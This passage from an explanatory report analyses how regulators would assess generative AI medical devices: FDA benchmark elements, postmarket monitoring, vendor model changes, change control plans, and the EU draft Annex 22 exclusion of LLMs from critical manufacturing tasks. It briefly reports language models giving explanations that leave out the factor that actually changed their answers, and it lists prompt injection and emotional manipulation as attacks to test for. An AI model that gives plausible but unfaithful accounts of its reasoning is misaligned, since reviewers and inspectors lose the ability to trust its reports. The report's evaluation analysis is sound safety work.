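*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is loose because independence affects how likely an error is to go unnoticed, but not how often the model makes one. A reliable insulin adviser and an unreliable one would therefore occupy the same place on the grid. That is defensible, since the grid is meant to suggest how much evidence a function needs, and the evidence should establish its reliability.

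Commenters found the boundaries vague. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The Chamber also fears that small differences in how a device is described could greatly change its regulatory burden, which would tempt makers to design products to avoid stricter requirements. The Chamber represents device makers and model vendors, who would benefit from lighter demands, but consistency would also matter to a strict regulator. Covington notes that the FDA paper does not specify the scrutiny for each region of the grid or relate the grid to the three existing device classes.

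### The ten benchmark elements

Before sale, the FDA would assess a device somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, with standard tests of competence followed by confirmation in clinical use. The standard tests, which the paper calls benchmarking, have ten elements. A maker would choose among them according to its device's intended use and risk. Innolitics lists them as follows:

| Element | Examples of what the tests would probe |
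|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Does the device spot an emergency in time, without referring everyone? |
| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drift in long chats, needless refusals |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special patient groups |
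| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations |
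| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing a tool's errors, a human check before irreversible steps |

The robustness element, R.1, covers repeatability and small changes in the input. Deliberate attacks fall under S.2. R.2 covers distribution shift caused by new groups of patients, but no element covers shift caused by a new hospital or a later year, which would show up mainly in monitoring. An infusion rate of 100 instead of 10 would probably show up under E.3.

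No element is named for explanation. The closest are E.4 and, to a lesser extent, S.3, which would penalise a device that does not disclose its uncertainty. As Innolitics summarises them, neither would test whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, so a clear and friendly but unfaithful explanation could do well on E.4. A maker that lists explanations as a risk control would have to add its own test, such as changing the factor given in the explanation and checking whether the answer changes.

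In US law, explanation matters earlier, because it can help determine whether software is a regulated device at all. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that one criterion for exempting clinical decision support software is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. This criterion creates an awkward incentive, because a maker could benefit from an explanation that only looks reviewable.

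### From the benchmark to the ward

The FDA wants makers to test the final device as users will meet it, "not the foundation model standing alone". Prompts, retrieval, safety filters and the user interface all affect the result, as they did when SmartGuideline and GPT-4o answered the same kinds of questions so differently. A vendor's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of how a pump containing the vendor's model will perform. Changing only the prompt also produces a device the maker has not tested.

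Benchmarks may miss what happens among real users, so the paper describes five forms of clinical confirmation, roughly in order of rigour and of patients' exposure. For the bedside assistant, they might look like this:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs last year's questions from real wards through the device.
2. Shadow deployment: the device runs on a live ward, but staff do not see its answers.
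3. Standardised patient interactions: trained actors play patients, or here perhaps nurses, in set scenarios.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. Prospective study: staff use the device in care and researchers follow the results, sometimes in a randomised trial.

A maker would not always need the fifth. But shadow deployment, like a retrospective test, cannot reveal automation bias, because nobody acts on the output. A product whose safety depends on nurses noticing errors needs at least one test in which nurses see those errors. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA similarly suggests measuring the person and the AI together for some uses. The agency also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care.

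Expert judges should be independent of the maker and of the model's developer, and Innolitics quotes a passage that applies the same expectation to a language model used as a judge. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025), which has an FDA corresponding author, had already sorted evaluation methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models, to examine how each trades rigour against practicality and scale. An independent judge can still be inaccurate. Philips's grading model gave high scores to almost everything, and an independent one could do the same.

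### Writing requirements for open-ended answers

The most important objection for an engineer is Lenz's point that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the written requirements a maker sets before designing the product. The paper acknowledges that generative devices produce varied outputs, but it does not explain how to write design inputs for them. Lenz thinks it should have done so before discussing risk and assessment.

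A requirement such as "The pump shall never deliver more than 10 millilitres an hour" is easy to test. But a patient who asks an insulin app "Why am I so high after lunch?" could get dozens of different good answers, and no answer key can list them all. The maker can instead specify properties that every acceptable answer must have. For example, the app shall ask about the last dose if the patient has not mentioned it. It shall not suggest a dose above the clinician's maximum. It shall send a patient who is vomiting and has high ketones, a sign of ketoacidosis, to urgent care. Graders can check each property separately, and the maker can set a threshold for each.

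Like any list of hazards, this covers only the faults somebody thought of. An answer could meet all three requirements and still blame the wrong food. Narrowing the intended use reduces the problem because it leaves fewer kinds of question to write requirements for. The Chamber of Commerce similarly proposes that the FDA evaluate defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, and drop the word "competency", which could suggest a general ability that nobody has tested.

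Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. If so, a maker can file the results with its existing verification and validation records. Confusion is more likely in a device that combines generative functions with ordinary ones, because the same kind of test would have two names.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

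The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. This may be the most consequential idea in the paper. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model.

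Innolitics strongly favours relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale examines one version in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could predict, and that the cost of monitoring comes after a company has begun to earn money. The consultancy sells this kind of work, and its author had proposed the change to the agency in 2024, but the argument has some force because rare errors do escape tests before sale.

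Monitoring finds wrong answers after they have reached users. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers a week, 0.5% of them are wrong, and clinicians review 100 at random. The reviewers have a 39% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. That may be tolerable for advice on a mild rash, but for insulin doses a maker would also want automatic checks on every answer, or more evidence before sale. The FDA asks whether software agents could do part of the monitoring and how makers should evaluate those agents.

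Lenz doubts that the agency will follow through. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to rely on this. US quality rules also tie repeated verification to design changes, but a generative device can drift even when its design hasn't changed.

The paper does not say who would do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is plainly right for repeated benchmarks, since a hospital has neither the test set nor the old versions. But developers rarely learn what happened to a patient unless the hospital tells them, so hospitals need some role in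 monitoring.

### When the vendor changes the model

If the hazard-drafting assistant and the bedside assistant both run on a third-party model, they share a weakness because the vendor can change the tested system while the maker's own components stay the same. According to the FDA's summary, its digital health advisory committee recommended that premarket evidence cover repeatability, error rates, hallucination rates and stress tests. The committee also noted that makers may find this evidence hard to supply for a third-party model.

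One remedy in the discussion paper is the Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would submit confidential information to the FDA, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, guardrails, and commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

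A maker can protect itself in three other ways, and it needs all of them because each has a gap.

**Version pinning** means the product always requests one fixed, dated version of the model. This prevents most silent changes. It may not cover the vendor's safety filters or the software that runs the model, and even a different batch size can alter an answer. Vendors also retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the move to a new one.

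**A notice clause** requires the vendor to announce changes in advance. It should cover changes to filters and hardware as well as to the model's weights. The notice period has to be longer than a full retest. If the maker needs eight weeks for its tests and the vendor gives 30 days' notice, the product will run on an untested model or be out of service for about four weeks. An obvious place for this clause, for high-risk systems in the EU, is the written agreement that the AI Act requires with suppliers.

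**Scheduled retesting** catches changes the vendor did not announce. The Innolitics article describes a 2024 question to the FDA about whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unexpected change by a cloud vendor. A nightly test would catch large changes quickly. But if an unchanged model crosses the alarm threshold by chance on 5% of nights, the maker will get about 18 false alarms a year, and staff will learn to ignore them. Detecting small declines requires a larger test that runs less often. The schedule should also include the explanation tests, since a new version might give the same rates while its stated reasons become less faithful.

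Once the maker knows of a change, it has to decide whether it may release the altered product. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering procedures ranging from having the maker record the change in its own quality system to requiring the agency's authorisation beforehand.

### Approving changes in advance

The predetermined change control plan falls between these. In its application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the limits on them, and the tests each must pass. If the regulator approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Covington notes that the first such plans in the US date from 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

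A plan for the bedside assistant could allow a newer version of the same vendor's model if it passes every original acceptance criterion on fresh questions, including those for infants. It could also require the old version to remain available for a month in case nurses report problems. The maker cannot describe the new model in the plan, since it may not exist when the plan is approved. The regulator would in effect approve the test and trust it to expose any new kind of fault. That seems reasonable for a system whose output comes from a short approved list, but much less so for one that answers freely.

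The MHRA explored these limits in the second phase of its AI Airlock. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records a meeting on 11 February 2026 about monitoring and change plans. Participants considered three products: an NHS tool that uses a language model to summarise patient records, a system that helps pharmacies assess possible skin cancers, and a research tool for inherited eye disease. The MHRA supports change plans, but UK device law does not yet formally provide for them. The report is not a statement of MHRA policy.

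Participants tested the agency's draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is "significant" and so needs reassessment. The flowchart covers the intended purpose first, then the product and model, then the impact. Participants agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same of a move from professional to lay users. The first stage is hard to apply when the intended purpose is worded broadly. If a product is already for "all patients", a maker could argue that adding children changes nothing.

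MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a companion workshop on purpose and validation, notes that a language model's output does not always match what its maker intended, especially without guardrails. A narrowly written purpose therefore also needs limits in the software. Otherwise, a change plan will rely on a boundary that the product does not stay within.

The technical size of a change was a poor guide to its significance. A new screen layout that shifts a decimal point could be more dangerous than retraining the model. Participants thought changes affecting interpretability or human oversight might be significant even without any known shift in performance. They also wanted change plans to exclude anything the maker cannot adequately monitor, though nobody has defined the minimum level of monitoring. A vendor's unannounced updates would be hard to include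 under that rule unless the contract requires the vendor to disclose them.

Workshop participants strongly agreed about cumulative change. Suppose a plan allows any update that loses no more than one percentage point of accuracy against the previous version. A product that starts at 97% can fall to 92% in five permitted updates. Comparing each update with the version the regulator originally assessed would stop the decline at 96%. It would not settle when small changes add up to a new product, a question the participants left open.

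A change plan also does not help if the vendor retires the approved version and its replacement fails the tests, because the maker then has no earlier version to return to. For the bedside assistant, the safest fallback is the approved table of rates, which nurses can read without a language model.

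## The argument for keeping generative AI out of critical tasks

Draft European rules would make working without a language model the norm for critical tasks in the manufacture of medicines, whereas for the bedside assistant it is a fallback. These rules are in draft Annex 22, which the European Commission opened for consultation in July 2025. The annex would add requirements on AI to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines and controlling their quality.

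An inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates from many countries align their rules. According to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the group was revising Annex 11, on computerised systems, when it decided to deal with AI separately. The AI annex would also matter outside the EU. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that two FDA staff serve on the drafting group, and Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that plants exporting to the EU have to follow EU GMP wherever they are.

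### What the draft permits

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers trained models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits a model only if it is static, so it does not keep learning in use, and deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs. Under the annex, generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". When they are used in non-critical work, qualified staff must make sure the outputs suit their purpose.

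For example, a plant that fills glass vials with a sterile drug could use a camera system with a trained image classifier to reject vials that contain particles. It could not use a language model to decide whether a deviation (a departure from the approved process) makes a batch unfit for sale, but it could probably use one to help write the annual review of the product's quality. A workshop held by ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, with panellists from EMA and the Swiss regulator, concluded that AI assistants can support non-critical steps of such processes if people remain accountable.

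The camera system would have to meet these conditions, among others:

| Subject | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Performance | Results at least as good as those of the process the model replaces |
| Test data | Data that played no part in development, training or validation, under access control |
| Feature attribution | A record, made during testing, of the features behind each decision, where applicable with SHAP, LIME or heat maps; a reviewer checks that they are relevant |
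| Confidence | A logged score for each decision, where applicable, and a threshold below which the firm considers an "undecided" result |
| Change control | An assessment of every change to the model, the system, the process or the objects it examines, to decide on retesting |
| Human review | If the firm tests the model less because a person makes the decision, records of that person's reviews and monitoring of their consistency |

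The drafters derive the exclusion from the requirement for static and deterministic models and give no further reason. The other clauses suggest a fuller argument:

1. A critical task needs a model that stays fixed and gives identical outputs for identical inputs.
2. It also needs test data that the model has provably never seen, recorded reasons for each decision, and a usable confidence score.
3. Generative models lack these properties.
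4. No other safeguard can make up for the lack.
5. Generative models should therefore stay out of critical tasks.

The draft does not state that other safeguards would be inadequate, but the conclusion does not follow without this premise.

### Identical outputs and variable assays

Engineers can make a language model give the same output every time it receives the same input, as Thinking Machines did by rewriting the software that ran one. If a drug maker ran such a model on its own computers, the model could meet the draft's definition of a deterministic model, but the draft would still exclude it from critical tasks because it is a language model.

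It is also worth asking what determinism adds to the evidence. Suppose the plant draws deviation reports at random and gives each one to a model once. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the model misjudges report *i*, and *N* is the number of reports the plant might produce, the failure rate is

*p* = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ

Each *p*ᵢ is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic model, but can lie anywhere between them for a model that samples its answers. In both cases, a randomly chosen report fails with probability *p*, so 300 independent reports without an error give the same upper bound on *p* of about 1%.

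If a deterministic model handled a report correctly in testing, it will do so again, and an inspector who reruns a decision will see what the plant saw. This helps in an investigation but has limited value for predicting how the model will handle the next report, which will differ from every report in the test. The camera system has the same limitation, since no two photographs of a vial are identical.

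GMP already allows for variation. Drapeau gives the example of a cell-based potency assay, which measures a drug's strength by its effect on living cells and never gives exactly the same result twice. Firms validate it by establishing how much it varies, setting acceptance criteria and monitoring it. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes the same point about visual inspection. A laboratory can also reduce the variation by averaging repeated measurements. If single results have a standard deviation of 15%, the average of nine independent results has a standard deviation of 15%/√9 = 5%.

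The best reply is that a language model's errors are harder to average out and to check for than an assay's. Assay results usually scatter around a central value, so repeated measurements can be averaged, and the laboratory can measure a reference sample of known strength in the same run. A language model may classify 99 deviations correctly and then call a contaminated batch safe. "Safe" and "contaminated" cannot be meaningfully averaged, and a vote over several runs does not correct a mistake that the model repeats. A control question with a known answer is a weaker check than a reference sample, because the model can answer it correctly and still misread the next report.

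A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, which generative models often do not, but it can still make errors. A deterministic camera model that has never seen a certain kind of glass flake may miss it every time. A plant needs limits on how often errors occur and how serious they are, and consistent outputs don't guarantee those limits.

### Who can freeze the model

Freezing a model is technically simple because its weights change only when somebody changes them. However, a vendor may control the weights, and Drapeau points out that change control offers little protection against changes the manufacturer cannot observe. Version pinning and a contract clause requiring notice of changes reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

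This is a strong objection to many rented models, generative or not. A rented image classifier could also change without notice, but a language model run on the manufacturer's own computers can be as static as the camera system.

The draft already contains more precise protections than the exclusion. It requires measures to detect unauthorised changes, and the manufacturer must have and review the documentation on training and testing even if a supplier did the work. Many hosted language models would probably fail these requirements without the exclusion. The exclusion therefore makes the most difference for models that the manufacturer runs and controls itself, where unseen changes are the least concern.

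### Test data that nobody can prove are new

If a model's training data included its test questions, a good score may reflect memorization. Under the draft, firms should restrict access to the test data and record when and how often they use it. People who have seen the data should not train the same model unless they work in a pair with a colleague who has not seen it. These rules work for a firm that trained its own camera system.

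Drapeau considers it impossible to prove that test cases are independent of the training data when a vendor trained the model on a vast collection of web text. The user cannot inspect the collection, which may contain documents nearly identical to the test cases even if the firm never shared its own files.

The draft partly addresses this problem by letting firms collect test data after training is complete. A deviation report written in March cannot have been in the training data of a model finished in January. It may still resemble older reports, since plants tend to describe common faults in stock phrases. That resemblance does not make the test misleading if future reports will be equally repetitive. But a test that contains only familiar faults does not show whether the model can analyze a rare one.

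Time is the greater obstacle. A plant that records 40 deviations a month needs seven and a half months to collect 300 new cases. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, the plant never finishes a test on the current version. It could not easily reach 300 sooner by adding synthetic cases like those Philips used, because the draft advises against test data from generative AI unless the firm fully justifies them. Testing on the vendor's servers also gives the vendor a copy of the questions, so the contract would have to forbid training on them.

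### Recorded reasons and confidence scores

A language model can always give a reason for its decision, but Drapeau warns that the reason may be only a plausible story, which can be worse than no explanation if it gives an inspector unjustified confidence. The hint experiments support this warning, since the models' explanations often left out the factor that had changed their answers.

SHAP and LIME, the draft's own remedy, have a similar weakness. They can rank features wrongly even for the models the draft permits, and a reviewer who finds the highlighted features relevant has confirmed only that the explanation is plausible. A plant can also test a language model's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the output changes. Requiring recorded reasons therefore favours simple models over opaque ones, but does little to distinguish a language model from a deep image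 classifier, which the draft allows.

The argument about confidence is stronger, because a plant can calibrate the camera system's scores directly, whereas a language model's token probabilities are a poor indicator of whether its answer is true. For a language model, the plant would have to calibrate another measure, such as how often repeated answers agree.

ISPE (2025), in its response to the consultation, proposed other measures for advanced models. One is the Brier score, the average of

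(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability that an answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a model that is often confidently wrong gets a bad score. This suits the classification of deviations, where experts can mark each answer as right or wrong. ISPE also lists coherence, which is a poor measure of safety because an invented account can be perfectly coherent.

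### Which tasks count as critical

ISPE objects to dividing all applications into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees. It cites existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. It also complains that the draft never defines "direct impact".

How much the exclusion covers may depend on the second complaint. Purolea's AI agents wrote specifications and production records, and US rules required its quality unit to approve them. If a person's approval makes the impact indirect, a firm could use a language model for almost any document that somebody signs, and the exclusion would have little effect. If approval makes no difference, the exclusion covers a lot of ordinary office work, including first drafts that several people later check.

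Drapeau observes that the draft does not mention agents. A firm has to classify an agent by its properties, and an agent built on a language model counts as generative even if its task is narrow.

### Whether human review can fill the gap

For permitted models, the draft already allows one safeguard to replace another. A firm may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, provided the firm defines that person's responsibility and monitors their performance. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. Drapeau reads this as a general rule that weaker assurance about the model calls for stronger assurance about the people, and sees no reason to exclude generative models from it, since GMP has always relied on people who give different answers on different days.

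Drapeau models this on the aseptic process simulation, in which operators fill vials with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, and any microbes that grow reveal contamination. The room, equipment and operators pass or fail together. A plant would likewise qualify a particular reviewer to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. The reviewer would have to work under realistic time pressure and find planted faults, such as an invented reference, an altered fact or an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation.

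This is far better than a certificate in "AI awareness", but it requires a lot of testing. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the plant can be 95% confident only that the reviewer's detection rate is above about 72%. If 25 reviewers use a system that the vendor materially updates four times a year, the plant has to reassess 100 qualifications a year. Drapeau also concedes that reviewers may have to catch failures they cannot see in the finished text, and that automation bias makes this harder.

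In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such a review failed. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read deviation reports, asked follow-up questions and proposed a risk level. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low, although some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging, and it gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

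Comparing results over time can expose such a fault sooner. If 15% of deviations at other sites were high-risk, a run of 20 with none would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and a run of 40 about 0.15% of the time. A packaging site may have fewer serious deviations than other sites, so such a run would only be a reason to look more closely.

The case is evidence against relying on reviewers alone. It does not support the determinism requirement either, because a deterministic model would have made the same mistake every time. The more relevant clauses are those on dividing test data by site and on checking whether inputs still match the intended use. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

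The strongest argument against a categorical exclusion comes from requiring a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose quality staff misjudge 8% of deviations, and a language model with human review misjudges 5%. Excluding the model would then preserve the worse process. But Drapeau thinks few firms could show such an improvement today, because most have never measured their staff's error rate.

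A defender of the exclusion can answer that an average does not show how errors cluster. Staff at 20 plants make partly different mistakes, and a colleague may notice one of them, whereas a model used at all 20 can make the same mistake everywhere on the same day. The 5% might also include more serious errors than the 8% did. These are reasons to set separate criteria for serious errors and to introduce a model at one plant first. They justify complete exclusion only where the plant could not detect such an error before the medicine reached patients.

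### Proven performance or explanation

The draft calls for both extensive testing and recorded reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for years about whether good evidence from testing makes recorded reasons unnecessary.

Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argued that medicine often has to do without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain, but they had evidence that both drugs helped. Theories about mechanisms can also be wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may fail in a trial. London argued that insisting on explainable models when they are less accurate can harm patients. He wanted developers to restrict a model to the tasks on which they have shown it to be accurate.

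*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) recommends thorough validation over current methods of explaining individual decisions. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but the doctor still has to guess what the model found there, and people tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. According to the paper, explanation methods are still useful for finding faults during development and for auditing a model as a whole.

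In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can read from the start. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She argued that readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data is well structured. She suggested barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

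Validation can miss dangerous errors, as in a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Models that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death had learned that asthma lowers it. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them, so test data from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, some could have died. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models consisted of readable rules.

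London's comparison with drugs is also limited, because the aspirin in a pharmacy is the same compound that researchers tested, whereas a vendor can change a language model and users can ask it new kinds of questions. His argument therefore works best for a frozen model with a narrow task. Where a readable alternative exists, Rudin's argument is at its strongest. For example, an approved table can give the pump's maximum rate, so there is no good reason to have a language model choose it. No readable model can yet summarise an open-ended investigation, so Rudin's proposed rule would not forbid using an opaque model for that task.

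Annex 22 falls awkwardly between the two camps. It permits opaque classifiers and calls for SHAP or LIME to explain them, although both camps distrust explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. But the draft calls for these explanations during testing, which is close to the use that Ghassemi and colleagues accepted. If a firm found that its camera system was relying on a reflection from the conveyor belt, it could correct the fault before using the system on real vials.

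Recent work has changed the argument but not settled it. Drapeau agrees with London that performance matters most, but wants firms to show how well the person and the model perform together. Barez and colleagues have shown why a language model's written reasoning needs its own tests before it counts as an explanation. If Cammarata's claim about readable neurons holds up, engineers may also be able to read parts of a model that nobody designed to be readable, which would weaken Rudin's sharp contrast. That evidence is still too incomplete to support releasing a batch.

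### From consultation to final text

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, although EMA's annual report gives 10 July as the start. It drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow LLMs in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position, according to the summary notes (EMA, 2026). At the time, the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year.

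By April, the drafters had finished reviewing the comments. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that one of the main themes was opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from a model's determinism to its effects on patients and product quality, and to how firms can reduce the risks.

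EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its *Good manufacturing practice* page lists questions for the experts, including how reliably guardrails can prevent invented data, how they can stay effective when the model changes, and what happens when they fail. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to AI regardless of guardrails and oversight. An exclusion could therefore be narrower, covering specific decisions instead of the technology as a whole.

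The first day of the workshop was public. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), the presenters for all six topics came from three industry associations, EFPIA, PDA and ISPE. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but the presentations probably favoured the firms that want to use the technology. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day, and EMA said it expected a report.

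The workshop suggests that EMA is seriously considering a change, but EMA has not committed to one. According to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors' group aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026 and had scheduled a meeting for 25 and 26 November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI give a later estimate of early 2027 for publication. As of December 2026, the published draft is still the one from July 2025, which contains the exclusion and does not yet bind manufacturers. EMA also plans general guidance on good machine learning practice, and participants at the June meeting asked for a discussion with GMP experts to keep the two documents consistent.
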